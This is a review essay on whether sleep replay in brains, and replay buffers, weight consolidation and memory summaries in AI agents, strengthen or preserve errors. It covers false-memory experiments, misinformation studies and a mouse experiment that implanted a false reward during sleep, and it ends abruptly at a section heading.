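# Can offline replay and consolidation entrench an agent's errors?

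## Replay, consolidation and what entrenching an error means

Replay means going over past experience to learn from it. The learner may retrieve the experience from storage or regenerate it. Consolidation means turning recent experience into a lasting and usually more compressed form. In people and other mammals, both happen largely during sleep and quiet rest. Engineers have built AI systems that do similar things, such as game-playing programs that train on records of their own past moves, language models that write practice material for themselves, and software agents that condense a day's logs into notes for the next day.

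People build systems that replay and consolidate experience because these processes help a learner get more out of each event and retain more of what it knew before. But the experience may be misleading, and so may the learner's summary of it. An offline pass is one round of replay or consolidation with no new experience coming in, so the learner has no outside information to check either against. Repetition might then make an error harder to correct. It might also expose the error, because an experience that looked convincing alone can look odd when compared with many others.

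Sleep researchers, reinforcement learning researchers and builders of language-model agents have gathered evidence on whether replay and consolidation entrench errors, but they measure different things. Comparing their results requires some background on why replay exists and a definition of "entrenched" that applies to both a sleeping student's memories and an agent's text file.

### Two stores in the brain

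The usual starting point is complementary learning systems theory, set out in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995). The theory divides memory between two stores. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, changes its connections quickly and can store an episode after one exposure. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, changes only a little with each experience and so gradually learns what many experiences have in common. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus reactivates recent episodes, and each reactivation slightly changes the neocortical connections. After enough reactivations, the memory can be recalled without the hippocampus.

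Some of the evidence comes from an experiment that McClelland and colleagues model. Kim and Fanselow gave rats 15 pairings of a tone with a shock, then removed the hippocampus 1, 7, 14 or 28 days later. Rats operated on after one day showed hardly any fear when they returned to the place where the shocks had happened. The longer the delay before surgery, the more fear remained, so the memory had come to depend less on the hippocampus over those weeks.

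Writing new memories straight into the neocortex would risk catastrophic forgetting (called catastrophic interference in the older literature), in which a neural network that learns something new without revisiting old material tends to overwrite what it already knew. McCloskey and Cohen showed this in 1989 with a standard memory task. A learner masters a list of word pairs, such as locomotive–dishtowel, and then a second list that gives the same first words new partners, such as locomotive–banana. People who have learned the second list can still recall more than half of the first. McCloskey and Cohen's network had lost practically all of the first list before it got a single item of the second one right.

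McClelland and colleagues added an example that bears more directly on false beliefs. They took a network that had already learned about plants and animals and taught it that penguins are birds that swim and cannot fly. When they trained it on the penguin facts alone, it learned them fast but began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as swimmers that cannot fly. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old examples, the network learned much more slowly, but its existing knowledge suffered almost no damage. So a learner can acquire many false beliefs from true information if it learns that information without revisiting what it already knows. Replay is the proposed remedy, since it lets the brain mix new episodes with old ones even though they happened at different times.

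The remedy loses some detail because hippocampal traces fade while the neocortex is still learning from them. The neocortex easily learns what many episodes share but often misses the idiosyncratic particulars of a single episode. McClelland and colleagues note, though, that even an arbitrary one-off event can be consolidated if the brain reactivates it often enough.

They also wrote the race down as a pair of simple equations. The hippocampal trace, with strength S_h, decays exponentially. The neocortical trace, with strength S_c, changes at each time step by

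C·S_h·(1 − S_c) − D_c·S_c

where C is the rate of consolidation and D_c the rate at which the neocortical trace decays. In their fit to the rat experiment the hippocampal trace fades at about 5% a day and the neocortical one at about 1%. After four weeks the original is down to a quarter of its starting strength, and the slower copy is still there. Nothing in the expression depends on whether the memory is true. A false trace of a given strength consolidates exactly as well as a true one, and the detailed record that might have contradicted the copy is the first to go.

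Twenty years later, Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, revised the theory in two ways that matter for errors. The first concerns what the brain replays. Recordings from rodents show that replay favours routes that led to reward and can join pieces of separate journeys into a path the animal never took. Kumaran and colleagues propose that the hippocampus uses this selectivity to give rare but important events more weight than their frequency alone would give them. For example, a child who has met many friendly dogs and one vicious one should give the vicious one more weight than a simple average would. They leave open when such reweighting gives the neocortex a biased picture of the world.

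The other revision concerns how fast the neocortex learns. Rats that had spent weeks learning which flavour signalled food at which spot in an arena could then learn two new flavour–place pairs from one exposure each, and the new memories survived removal of the hippocampus two days later. The neocortex seems to absorb new information quickly when it fits what is already stored there, and slowly when it does not. This suggests, though the rat experiments did not test it, that a mistake that fits existing beliefs should be learned quickly, while the correction, which by then contradicts them, should be learned slowly.

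*The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* describes later findings that complicate the picture of a simple transfer from hippocampus to neocortex, including stabilizing processes inside single cells and single brain regions. Competing theories hold that some memories depend on the hippocampus permanently. These anatomical details matter little here, because the idea that applies to machines is the combination of a fast, detailed store with a slow, general one, and the offline transfer of information between them.

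### Where an AI agent consolidates

An AI agent, meaning a program that takes actions and learns from the results, can do its offline work in three places.

The oldest is the replay buffer, a store of past experiences from which an agent repeatedly draws training examples. Kumaran and colleagues say it played a critical part in the success of the Deep Q-Network, the first neural network to reach human-level play across a wide variety of Atari games. The buffer holds raw records of what the agent saw and did, and training turns them into skill.

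The skill is stored in the weights, the numerical strengths of the network's connections. Most language models' weights stop changing once the models go into service, so their knowledge goes out of date, and updating them one batch at a time runs into catastrophic forgetting again. Learning from a stream of experience without restarting from scratch is the problem of continual learning. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes alternating a waking phase, in which the model takes in new data, with a sleep phase, in which it receives little or none. In the sleep phase, the model first transfers recent knowledge from fast-changing parts of the network into newly activated parameters in slower ones, then trains on "dreams", synthetic data it generates.

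The third place is a text memory, which consists of notes that a language-model agent writes and later rereads. In an example from Du's *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a user corrects the format of a date on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the agent condenses the three corrections into one lasting note that the user prefers day before month. Such a note is a lesson, meaning a rule or summary written from raw records and kept for later use. Commercial products already do this. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions, extracts patterns and curates its memories.

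Buffers, weights and lessons differ in how much of the original experience remains available to check. A buffer keeps each record until newer ones push it out. Training leaves only a slight adjustment to many weights, and nobody can recover the episode from them. A lesson is easy to read, but people can check it only if the agent kept the logs behind it. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) calls this property reversibility and argues that it usually matters more than how cleverly a system chooses what to keep. The paper also notes that agents compress the same memory repeatedly, while hardly anyone measures the harm this does.

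### When an error counts as entrenched

An error is entrenched if offline passes leave it stronger, or harder to remove with contrary evidence, than it would be without them. We can measure this by the error's strength and by the amount of contrary evidence needed to remove it.

An error's strength is how much it affects what the learner does. For a person, it might be the chance of "remembering" a word that was not on a study list. For a game-playing program, it might be how much the program overestimates a move's value. For an agent with a text memory, it might be how often the agent follows a bad rule.

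Resistance is the amount of fresh evidence needed to bring the error below some fixed level. Fresh evidence is new information from the world, rather than from the learner's own outputs. Resistance can be high even when the error is weakly held. Suppose a buffer holds a million records from before a door was locked and ten thousand from after. If the program draws records at random, only about one training example in a hundred will come from after the door was locked, so the program may be slow to correct even a weak belief that the door opens.

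Both measures need to compare the learner with one that had the same experience but no offline pass, not just with itself before the pass. Suppose a person makes a certain memory error 40% of the time in the evening and 35% of the time after a night's sleep. That looks like improvement. But if the rate fell to 20% in people who stayed awake for the same number of hours, then sleep preserved an error that would otherwise have faded, and by the strength measure it entrenched the error. Machine experiments also need to control for the extra training steps that an offline pass usually brings, since those alone might account for the difference.

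Measured this way, an offline pass can do any of four things to an error.

Consolidation can create an error. People who study lists of related words may come to remember a related word that they were never shown, and researchers are investigating whether sleep adds to the effect. *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* (Sun, Advani and colleagues, 2023) gives a clearer demonstration in a simulation. It connected a "notebook", representing the hippocampus, to a "student", representing the neocortex. The notebook stored 100 examples from an environment whose outputs were partly random, and recalled them accurately throughout. The student trained on them repeatedly. At a moderate level of noise, its predictions for new cases improved for a while and then got worse, as it began to learn random variation in the 100 examples as if it were a rule. At a very high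 level of noise, any replay could do harm. Replay can therefore entrench an error even when every stored record is accurate.

A pass can also correct errors. In the same simulation, more replay always improved predictions when the environment was fully predictable. An untrained student is wrong about nearly everything at first, and replaying reliable records corrects those errors.

Preservation is harder to notice because the pass only stops the error from fading, without adding to it. This counts as entrenchment if the comparison learner's error would have faded over the same period.

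Lastly, a replay pass can amplify an error that is already there. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that in post-traumatic stress disorder one terrible event comes to dominate memory through "a runaway process of repeated reactivation". The memory may be accurate, but its weight grows out of proportion, and so does the expectation that the event will recur. McClelland and colleagues noted in 1995 that reactivating a hippocampal trace might strengthen it and so make the next reactivation more likely. They left this effect out of their simulations for simplicity, and cited evidence that the hippocampus is less changeable during some phases of sleep, which would damp the loop.

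### A small model of a growing error

Some arithmetic helps to show when amplification matters. The model below is an illustration only; it comes from no published study and fits no data. Let e(t) be the size of an error after round t, where a round is one offline pass followed by some contact with the world:

e(t+1) = (1 − a)·g·e(t) + b

The gain g is the factor by which the offline pass multiplies the existing error. A gain of 1 preserves the error, a higher gain amplifies it and a lower one reduces it. The share of fresh evidence in the learner's input each round is a, and this evidence is assumed to remove the same share of the error. The new error added each round is b, whether from misleading experience or from the pass itself.

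If the product (1 − a)·g is below 1, the error levels off at b / (1 − (1 − a)·g). Otherwise, it never levels off. The table gives the outcome for a few values. Its last column shows how many rounds the old error would take to halve if new errors stopped arriving, which is a rough measure of resistance.

| Gain of the pass (g) | Fresh evidence (a) | Error settles at | Rounds to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
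| 0.9 | 0.20 | 3.6b | 2.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 5b | 3.1 |
| 1.1 | 0.20 | 8.3b | 5.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 6.9b | 4.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 20b | 13.5 |
| 1.1 | 0.05 | keeps growing | never |

The rows with a gain of 1 represent a learner without offline passes, which neither forgets nor rehearses. With 20% fresh evidence, a pass that inflates errors by a tenth raises the final error from 5b to about 8.3b and makes it slower to remove, so the error is entrenched on both measures but stays bounded. With only 5% fresh evidence, the same pass makes the existing error grow by 4.5% a round, in addition to the new error added each round. The difference between the two cases is hard to see early on. After ten rounds the errors are roughly 6b and 12b, and after fifty they are about 8b and 178b. At this gain, the tipping point between bounded and unbounded error is a little over 9% fresh evidence.

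Colaco and Lahjouji expect that when an agent repeatedly summarizes its memory and cannot go back to the originals, its errors will grow faster than linearly with the number of summaries. If the agent can still retrieve the originals, they expect its errors to stay flat. In the model, with no fresh evidence and a gain of exactly 1, the error grows linearly, by b each round. Faster growth needs something like a gain above 1, with earlier mistakes causing later ones.

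The model leaves out the ceilings on real errors. Nobody can misremember a word more than 100% of the time, so "keeps growing" means only that the error approaches its ceiling. Because the model represents error as a single number, it also can't distinguish one firmly held false belief from a hundred loosely held ones, or show one error causing another. The gain is unlikely to stay fixed, because brains and programs replay experiences selectively, and a striking mistake may come up more often than a dull one.

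The model's treatment of fresh evidence is probably its weakest part. It assumes that evidence corrects an error equally well however established the error is, whereas the rat experiments on prior knowledge suggest that contradictory information is learned slowly. It also treats *a* as set by the world, but when an agent acts, its error can change *a*. For example, an agent whose notes wrongly list a tool as broken will stop using it, and its share of fresh evidence about that tool will then be zero.

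## Sleep and false word memories in people

Most of the evidence on sleep and false memory comes from one laboratory task, called the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) task, in which people study lists of related words and later remember a word that was on none of them. Mak, O'Hagan and colleagues used twenty such lists in *A registered report testing the effect of sleep on Deese-Roediger-McDermott false memory* (2023). One list was *nurse, sick, lawyer, medicine, health, hospital, dentist, physician*.

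People tend to add the word *doctor*, the critical lure, which is closely related to the whole list but absent from it. In earlier norms for the twenty themes, the rate of false recall varied from 35% for *foot* to 65% for *window*, and was 60% for *doctor*.

Experimenters test memory in one of two ways. In free recall, participants write down every word they can remember. In recognition, they see or hear words one at a time and say whether each is old or new. If a participant in free recall writes a word that is neither a studied word nor a lure, such as *coconut*, it counts as an intrusion. The number of intrusions is a rough measure of how readily someone writes down words they never saw.

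The task suits the question of entrenchment because the experimenter knows exactly which words each participant studied. Consolidation might also be expected to produce this kind of error. If the neocortex keeps what many episodes have in common and loses their details, it should keep something like *doctor* and lose *dentist*.

In the usual sleep experiment, one group studies the lists at about nine in the evening and takes the test at nine the next morning, while another studies at nine in the morning and takes the test at nine that evening. Both wait twelve hours. The waking group serves as the comparison learner, though an imperfect one, because the brain also consolidates memories during the day and new material from that day may interfere with the old.

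### Three explanations and their predictions

According to fuzzy-trace theory, studying a list of words leaves two kinds of memory. A verbatim trace holds a word's surface details, such as its typeface or the voice that read it out. A gist trace holds the words' meanings and how they relate. People generally forget verbatim traces faster. While those traces last, a person can recall seeing *nurse* and can reject *doctor*, which wasn't on the list, because no such details come to mind for it. Once only the gist is left, *doctor* fits what the person remembers as well as *nurse* does.

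The theory makes no firm prediction about sleep. Sleep might strengthen verbatim and gist traces equally, one more than the other, or only one of them. False recall should fall if sleep strengthens only the verbatim traces and rise if it strengthens only the gist traces.

The activation/monitoring account explains false memories without a separate gist memory. It treats vocabulary as a network in which reading one word partly activates its neighbours. *Nurse*, *hospital* and *physician* each pass some activation to *doctor*, until *doctor* feels familiar. At the test, the participant must judge whether a word feels familiar because it was on the list or because it merely came to mind, which is called source monitoring. A false memory requires both the activation and a lapse in monitoring. Some experiments suggest that activation spreads more effectively during sleep, which would lead people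 to falsely remember more lures, but there is also evidence that people monitor sources better after sleep, which would reduce these errors.

Only the "information overlap to abstract" model, which Lewis and Durrant proposed in 2011, is specifically about sleep. In this model, when the sleeping brain replays several related memories, the elements they share become active more often than the elements unique to each, so the shared elements gain the most strength. In a DRM list the shared element is the lure, so the model clearly predicts more false memories after sleep.

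Other sleep researchers have predicted the reverse. If sleep preserves the sensory details of the studied words, or clears away irrelevant material so that those words are easier to retrieve, people should reject the lure more easily.

### More false recall, less false recognition

Payne, Schacter and colleagues (2009), in *The role of sleep in false memory formation*, played eight lists of twelve words to 140 students at two colleges in the Boston area. After twelve hours, the students who had slept wrote down an average of 3.6 of the eight lures, and those who had stayed awake wrote down 2.9. The sleepers also recalled more of the 96 studied words (21.9 against 15.7) but made slightly fewer intrusions (5.6 against 6.2), so they were not writing down more words of every kind.

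As a baseline, Payne and colleagues tested another 45 students just 20 minutes after they studied the words. Compared with that baseline, false recall was 22% lower after a day awake and 2% higher after a night's sleep, a rise too small to distinguish from no change. Recall of studied words was 43% lower after the day awake and 29% lower after the night's sleep. The sleep group's result counts as entrenchment by the strength measure because false recall fell only in the group that stayed awake, although the evidence for the difference between the two groups was borderline (p = 0.05).

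McKeon, Pace-Schott and Spencer (2012), in *Interaction of Sleep and Emotional Content on the Production of False Memories*, also found more false recall after sleep for both emotionally neutral and negative lists.

In the same year as Payne's study, Fenn, Gallo and colleagues found a different result using recognition tests. In the three experiments in *Reduced false memory after sleep*, people who had slept accepted fewer lures than people who had stayed awake (69% against 76%, 74% against 86%, and 63% against 73%). Recognition of studied words did not differ between the groups. In the third experiment, sleepers were also ten percentage points less likely to accept unrelated new words. In that experiment at least, sleep seems to have made people better at rejecting unseen words in general, rather than lures in particular.

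Diekelmann, Landolt and colleagues (2008), in *Sleep Loss Produces False Memories*, asked whether the error arises overnight, as the memory settles, or during the test. In the first of their four recognition experiments, people who had stayed up all night after studying accepted 88% of the lures the next morning, more than people who had slept (77%) or people tested after an ordinary day awake (75%). The sleepers did no worse than the people tested after a day awake.

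The next two experiments separated the effect of sleep after learning from that of tiredness at the test. When everyone slept on the first night and only some slept on the second, those who took the test without sleep accepted more lures (86% against 76%). When the groups differed only on the first night, and everyone had a recovery night before the test, both accepted 80%, so this third experiment showed no effect of sleep after learning. It is the cleanest of the four tests of consolidation, because both groups studied at the same hour, took the test at the same hour and arrived rested.

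In the last experiment, everyone stayed up all night, then took either 200 milligrams of caffeine or a placebo an hour before the test. The caffeine group accepted 74% of the lures, and the placebo group accepted 83%. Since caffeine reduced the errors, they look more like a failure of checking in a tired brain than entrenched errors.

Sleep might both maintain the tendency to remember the lure and improve source monitoring, which would reconcile the results of the two kinds of test. A recognition test presents the word for participants to check, so better monitoring can offset that tendency. In free recall, participants have to generate their own cues, and they are likely to generate the lure.

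*When does sleep affect veridical and false memory consolidation?* (Newbury and Monaghan, 2018) pooled the available DRM experiments, which had 596 participants. Newbury and Monaghan counted thirteen experiments, while Mak and colleagues counted twelve in the same set because one experiment appears as two separate groups. The results below are standardized differences, for which 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. A positive number means more false memories after sleep.

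| Experiments pooled | Difference (sleep minus wake) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.13 | −0.28 to 0.54 |
| Free recall | 0.61 | 0.02 to 1.19 |
| Recognition | −0.15 | −0.63 to 0.33 |
| Lists of 10 words | 0.92 | 0.54 to 1.30 |
| Lists of 12 words | 0.32 | −0.28 to 0.91 |
| Lists of 15 words | −0.50 | −0.82 to −0.17 |

Overall, sleep had no reliable effect. List length mattered most. Newbury and Monaghan suggest that studying a long list activates the lure so strongly that sleep can add little, while a short list activates it weakly enough for sleep to make a difference. That would explain why the effect disappears with long lists, but not why it reverses.

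There are other reasons for caution. Only three experiments used ten-word lists, and two came from Monaghan's laboratory. Every experiment with fifteen-word lists used a recognition test, so list length is partly confounded with test type, although the effect of length remained when Newbury and Monaghan analyzed only the recognition experiments. The experiments were also small. Mak and colleagues put the median at about 28 people per group and estimated that detecting even a medium-sized effect would take at least 65.

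### A larger test with short lists

Mak and colleagues tested the short-list prediction in a registered report, meaning that the journal reviewed their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collected any data. This prevents researchers from trying many analyses and presenting the one that worked as if they had planned it.

After exclusions, the study had 488 participants aged 18 to 25, all recruited online. Each participant saw the twenty lists of eight words, one word every second and a half. In the memory test, they had ten minutes to type every word they could remember. The usual sleep and wake groups had 120 people each. Two control groups of 124 each took the test immediately, one in the morning and the other in the evening.

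| Average number recalled | Immediate, morning | Immediate, evening | After sleep (morning) | After wake (evening) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studied words (of 160) | 21.18 | 24.36 | 17.33 | 13.41 |
| Critical lures (of 20) | 2.41 | 2.69 | 2.73 | 2.51 |
| Intrusions | 4.67 | 5.62 | 6.78 | 10.10 |

The study needed control groups because the sleep group took the test in the morning and the wake group took it in the evening, so any difference between them might come from the time of day rather than sleep. Earlier DRM studies had found no effect of time of day, but here the evening controls made about 20% more intrusions than the morning controls. Mak and colleagues suggest that a day of reading and conversation interferes with memory for where a word came from. The gap between the wake and sleep groups was larger, at 49%, so they concluded that sleep reduces intrusions beyond the effect of time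 of day.

The time-of-day effect may be weaker than their analysis suggests. They used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of a count is about equal to its average. These counts varied far more than that. The wake group had an average of 10.10 and a standard deviation of 13.65, which is a variance of about 186. In a plain comparison of averages, the two control groups differ by only about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The sleep and wake groups differ by about 2.2 standard errors, which is harder to dismiss.

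On average, sleepers recalled 2.73 lures and the wake group 2.51, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.29). But the groups also differed in intrusions, which complicates the comparison. People who make many intrusions tend to recall many lures too, presumably because they write down whatever comes to mind. The wake group made far more intrusions, so it should have recalled more lures as well, but it did not. Following their registered plan, Mak and colleagues adjusted for each person's number of intrusions. After this adjustment, sleepers recalled more lures than non-sleepers who were equally prone to writing down unseen words, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.045). The median ratio of lures to intrusions was 0.61 after sleep and 0.30 after a day awake.

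Whether to adjust for intrusions depends on the question. The adjusted result is informative for a theory of how memory changes overnight, because it suggests that sleep shifts errors towards the theme of the list. But sleep may itself have reduced intrusions, for instance by improving source monitoring, and adjusting for them would then remove part of sleep's benefit from the result while leaving the harm. The unadjusted count is a better guide to whether people have more false memories after a night's sleep, and it shows no reliable increase.

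Mak and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The result for lures favoured no effect of sleep by about 500 to 1. That figure deserves less weight than its size suggests, because the approximation they used is known to lean towards the simpler hypothesis. It also favoured no effect of sleep on studied words, by more than 50 to 1, even though that benefit is among the better-supported findings in memory research.

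In Payne's study, false recall faded over a day awake, and sleep prevented the fading. In the larger study, false recall did not fade over a day awake, so there was no fading for sleep to prevent. The two control groups tested immediately recalled an average of about 2.55 lures, almost the same as the wake group twelve hours later, while recall of studied words was about a third lower in the delayed groups. Differences in the length and number of the lists may explain the discrepancy, but the larger study does not support the idea that a night's sleep generally preserves false memories that would fade over a day awake.

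One exploratory analysis bears more directly on consolidation. In every group, people who recalled more words from a list were more likely to recall its lure, but this link was weaker after sleep than after a day awake. Mak and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that memory for the theme had begun to separate from memory for the words. If so, a false memory could outlast memory of the experiences that produced it, much as a summary can outlast its source documents.

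These results don't strongly support any of the theories. If sleep strengthened only the gist, it should have produced more intrusions related to the lists, such as *clinic*, but sleepers made fewer intrusions overall, and theirs were no closer in meaning to the lures. If sleep strengthened only verbatim memory, lures should have declined. The overlap model predicts the adjusted increase in lures but doesn't readily explain the fall in intrusions. Fuzzy-trace theory and the activation/monitoring account can each explain all the results if sleep helps both of the processes that each describes. But neither theory predicted that combination in advance, so the fit is weak support for either.

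### The effect of an immediate test

In most of these experiments, nobody knows whether a participant already thought *doctor* was on the list before going to bed, so sleep could have preserved an existing error or the error could have formed overnight. Conte, Malloggi and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep and False Memory Production*, addressed this by testing people on half of the lists right after they heard them.

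Each participant went through both conditions a week apart, hearing eight lists of fifteen words before a night's sleep and eight others before a day awake. Eighteen people did free recall and twenty did recognition. Recognition again showed no difference between sleep and wake. In free recall, people recalled more lures after sleep than after a day awake, as in Payne's study, but only for lists without an early test. For lists with one, they recalled more lures after the day awake.

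People had already written down most of the lures they recalled from the tested lists twelve hours later. Conte and colleagues conclude that sleep protects errors made during study and does not generate new ones. This agrees with Payne's baseline, but it depends on the untested lists having followed the same pattern as the tested ones, since nobody recorded what participants believed about the untested lists before they slept.

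The sample was smaller than the 24 per group that Conte and colleagues had planned. For the key comparison on untested lists, the paper reports t = 1.77 and p = 0.016, but that t would normally correspond to a p of about 0.08, so one of the two may be a misprint. The reversal is still worth taking seriously because it suggests that stating an error once can matter more than sleeping afterward. People who had written down a lure and then spent the day awake were especially likely to write it down again.

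### Misinformation planted after an event

A word-list lure is a poor model of a false belief because nobody asserts it, nothing depends on it, and participants have no reason to care whether it is true. Misinformation experiments are a closer model. Participants watch an event, receive false details about it from someone else, and later report what they remember of the event. Day (2020), in *Sleep Both Increases Memory Distortion and Protects Against It*, cites three studies that found little or no correlation between susceptibility to word-list lures and susceptibility to misinformation.

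Day showed students a five-minute film of a robbery and then asked them questions that contained six false details. For example, Day asked what colour the thief's gloves were, although the thief wore none. Some students answered the questions just after the film, before a twelve-hour interval of sleep or wakefulness. Others answered them after the interval, just before the final test. Each of the four groups had 40 students, and the table shows how many of the false details they accepted as part of the film.

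| | Misinformation before the interval | Misinformation after the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slept | 56% | 37% |
| Stayed awake | 47% | 48% |

The timing of the false details made a large difference to people who slept but none to those who stayed awake. Day interprets this to mean that sleep merges the false details with the memory of the film if people encounter both before bed, and protects the memory if they encounter the false details the next morning.

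Entrenchment is best tested by comparing the two groups who received the misinformation before the interval, 56% against 47%. With only 40 people in each group, that difference is about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that the timing of misinformation matters more for people who sleep, but only a hint that sleeping after receiving it makes people more likely to believe it.

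A follow-up did not reproduce the pattern. Franco (2023), in *Timing of Misinformation Impacts False Memory Consolidation During Sleep*, reports Day's data as a first experiment and adds a second with 194 students in the four main groups. In the second, both sleepers and non-sleepers accepted more false details when the misinformation came after the interval. Franco describes the interaction between sleep and timing as non-significant but gives its p value as 0.018, so the result is hard to interpret. Students in the second experiment also saw each false detail once instead of twice, and nobody warned them before the test that they had received misinformation. Either change could explain the different outcome.

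Other researchers have presented the misinformation only after the interval, which tests whether sleep protects a true memory. *Sleep Increases Susceptibility to the Misinformation Effect* (2016) describes an experiment with 177 people in which misleading details had a larger effect after an overnight interval. Since the details came after the sleep, sleep cannot have consolidated them. People may have had a vaguer memory of the original event by then, or they may have learned the false details better because they were rested.

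van Rijn, Carter and colleagues (2017), in *Sleep does not cause false memories on a story-based test of suggestibility*, found no difference. Their 94 participants heard a story and, twelve hours later, answered leading questions about it. The story said that John worked in a bank, for example, and a question asked whether he was a bank director. Sleepers remembered the true story better but were no more or less likely to accept the suggestions. In Stepan, Dehnke and Fenn (2017), in *Sleep and eyewitness memory*, sleep helped: people who had slept after watching a mock crime made fewer false identifications from a line-up that did not include the culprit.

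Lack of sleep is a clearer hazard. In *Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory*, Lo, Chong and colleagues (2016) found that young adults took in more misinformation after one night without sleep, and that both they and adolescents did so after a week of five-hour nights. *Sleep Deprivation and False Memories* reports that missing sleep before witnessing an event increased errors, whereas missing it afterwards had no significant effect. If overnight consolidation were the main source of these errors, staying awake after the event should have reduced them.

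### How far the popular claim holds

Sleep strengthens false memories in some experiments, under particular conditions. The evidence is strongest for free recall of word lists by young adults, compared with a day awake, and even there the largest study found an increase only after adjusting for intrusions. The effect may also depend on age. Franco cites a 2022 experiment by Huan and colleagues in which sleep increased false memory in people aged 18 to 23 and decreased it in people aged 57 to 77. When sleep raises false recall, the studies with a baseline suggest that it mostly keeps errors from fading.

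These experiments concern the strength of an error. Almost no research has examined whether sleep makes an error harder to correct, and none of these experiments tested that directly. A direct test would let people sleep after learning a false detail, tell them plainly that it was false, and then measure how often they still reported it the next day or the next week, compared with people who had stayed awake.

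Day's study came closest to correcting people's errors. Before the test, the experimenter told every student that some details in the questions had not appeared in the film, and asked them to rely only on their memory of the film. Students who had slept on the misinformation still accepted 56% of it. But the warning did not identify the false details, and the study had no comparable unwarned group to show how much it helped. Confidence is indirect evidence, since people might give up a confident memory less readily. Neither Day nor Diekelmann and colleagues found that sleep made people more confident in their errors.

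The experiments also do not show whether replay caused the differences that did appear. A night's sleep includes replay, but it also spares people twelve hours of new words, conversations and distractions. Comparing sleepers with people who stayed awake cannot separate the effects of replay from those of less interference.

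## Experiments that change replay during sleep, and models of consolidation

A more direct test of replay would change what the brain replays without changing the rest of sleep. Researchers have come close to this in mice by acting on a single brain cell each time it fired during sleep. In people, they can only influence replay from outside, with sounds or smells.

### How researchers detect replay

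A rat's hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that each fire mainly when the rat is in one area, called the cell's place field. As the rat runs along a track, its place cells fire in the order of their fields, so an experimenter who records enough of them can work out the rat's position from their firing. When the rat rests or sleeps, its hippocampus produces sharp-wave ripples, bursts of fast electrical activity that last 40 to 120 milliseconds. Many place cells fire during these bursts, even though the rat is staying in one place. If they fire in the order their fields lie along a path, researchers count the burst as a replay of that path.

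*The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* describes how Wilson and McNaughton tied this activity to experience. They recorded 50 to 100 place cells at a time as rats slept, foraged on a circular platform, and slept again. Cells that had fired together during foraging tended to fire together again in the sleep that followed. Ripples also seem to matter for learning. In *Disruption of ripple-associated hippocampal activity during rest impairs spatial learning*, rats were worse at learning their way around when experimenters disrupted their neural activity during ripples.

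Gupta, van der Meer and colleagues (2010), in *Hippocampal replay is not a simple function of experience*, recorded rats in a maze with a left loop and a right loop. According to the review *Reactivation, Replay, and Preplay*, the rats ran only the left loop in some blocks of trials, only the right loop in others, and alternated in the rest, so they had visited some parts of the maze more recently than others. Replay did not favour the routes they had run most, and some sequences traced paths they had never taken. Gupta and colleagues concluded that replay covered every path physically available in the maze. Their rats were awake and resting, however, so the result may not carry over to sleep.

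A replayed path that a rat has never taken isn't necessarily an error, since the rat may have joined two real corridors into a real shortcut. *Prioritized experience replays on a hippocampal predictive map for learning* reports that rats replayed an efficient route before they started to use it, and that they needed replay to settle into the new behaviour. In *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, rats could see a baited arm of a maze but had not yet entered it, and their place cells already produced sequences for it. These sequences amounted to guesses, which were good in this case. None of these experiments shows whether the neocortex learns differently from a guess than from a memory.

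### A false reward learned during sleep

The clearest case of an error created offline comes from de Lavilléon, Lacroix and colleagues (2015), in *Explicit memory creation during sleep demonstrates a causal role of place cells*. They implanted mice with recording electrodes in the hippocampus and a stimulating electrode in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres. Mice find stimulation there rewarding and will repeatedly poke their noses into a hole to receive it.

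While each mouse explored an arena, the experimenters looked for one place cell with a single, clear place field. The mouse then slept in its home cage for an hour. Whenever a computer detected that cell firing during sleep, it triggered a tenth of a second of rewarding stimulation, with a delay of less than two milliseconds. After the mouse woke, the experimenters returned it to the arena for a series of one-minute trials. They started the first trial on the side opposite the place field, then varied the starting point, but never placed the mouse inside the field.

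All five mice now spent more time in the place field, on average four to five times as much as before. They also reached it sooner and seemed to head straight for it. Five other mice, stimulated while awake and walking through the field, showed about the same increase.

The preference depended on the stimulation being rewarding. Two further mice did not find it rewarding, and they developed no preference. Across all seven mice, those that found the stimulation more rewarding when awake also showed a larger preference after sleep (r = 0.85).

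No mouse in the sleep group had ever received a reward at that spot before it began to seek it out. The offline pass had created the error, whereas the sleep studies in people mostly suggest that sleep preserves existing errors. But the preference was clearest in the first two trials and weaker in the next two, after the mice had gone to the spot and found nothing. De Lavilléon and colleagues call this consistent with extinction, the fading of a learned response that is no longer rewarded, but add that they did not prove it statistically. A false expectation of reward is unusually easy to correct because it leads the animal to the place where it can discover there is no reward. If the stimulation had been unpleasant, the mice would presumably have avoided the spot, and the error might have lasted much longer.

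The experiment was small. Only 10 of the 40 implanted mice contributed to the main results, and the experimenters excluded most of the others because they found no suitable cell. They did not use random assignment or blinding. The size of the effect is more persuasive than the reported p value of 0.043, which their approximate test gives whenever all five animals change in the same direction. The exact two-sided test gives 0.0625, the lowest value possible with five animals.

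It's also unclear how much the result depended on replay in the strict sense. During slow-wave sleep, about 37% of the stimulations fell within ripples, far more than chance would produce, since ripples took up only 1.4% of that sleep. But more than half fell outside them, though the method may have missed some ripples. Because the false reward came from an electrode, the experiment shows that a brain can attach a value to a remembered place during sleep and act on it later, but not how often natural sleep attaches the wrong value. Medical Xpress (2015) reports that the researchers also cautioned that they had changed how the mice responded to an existing memory and had not made a wholly new one. The mice's map of the arena was as accurate as before.

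### Sounds and smells that weaken unwanted memories

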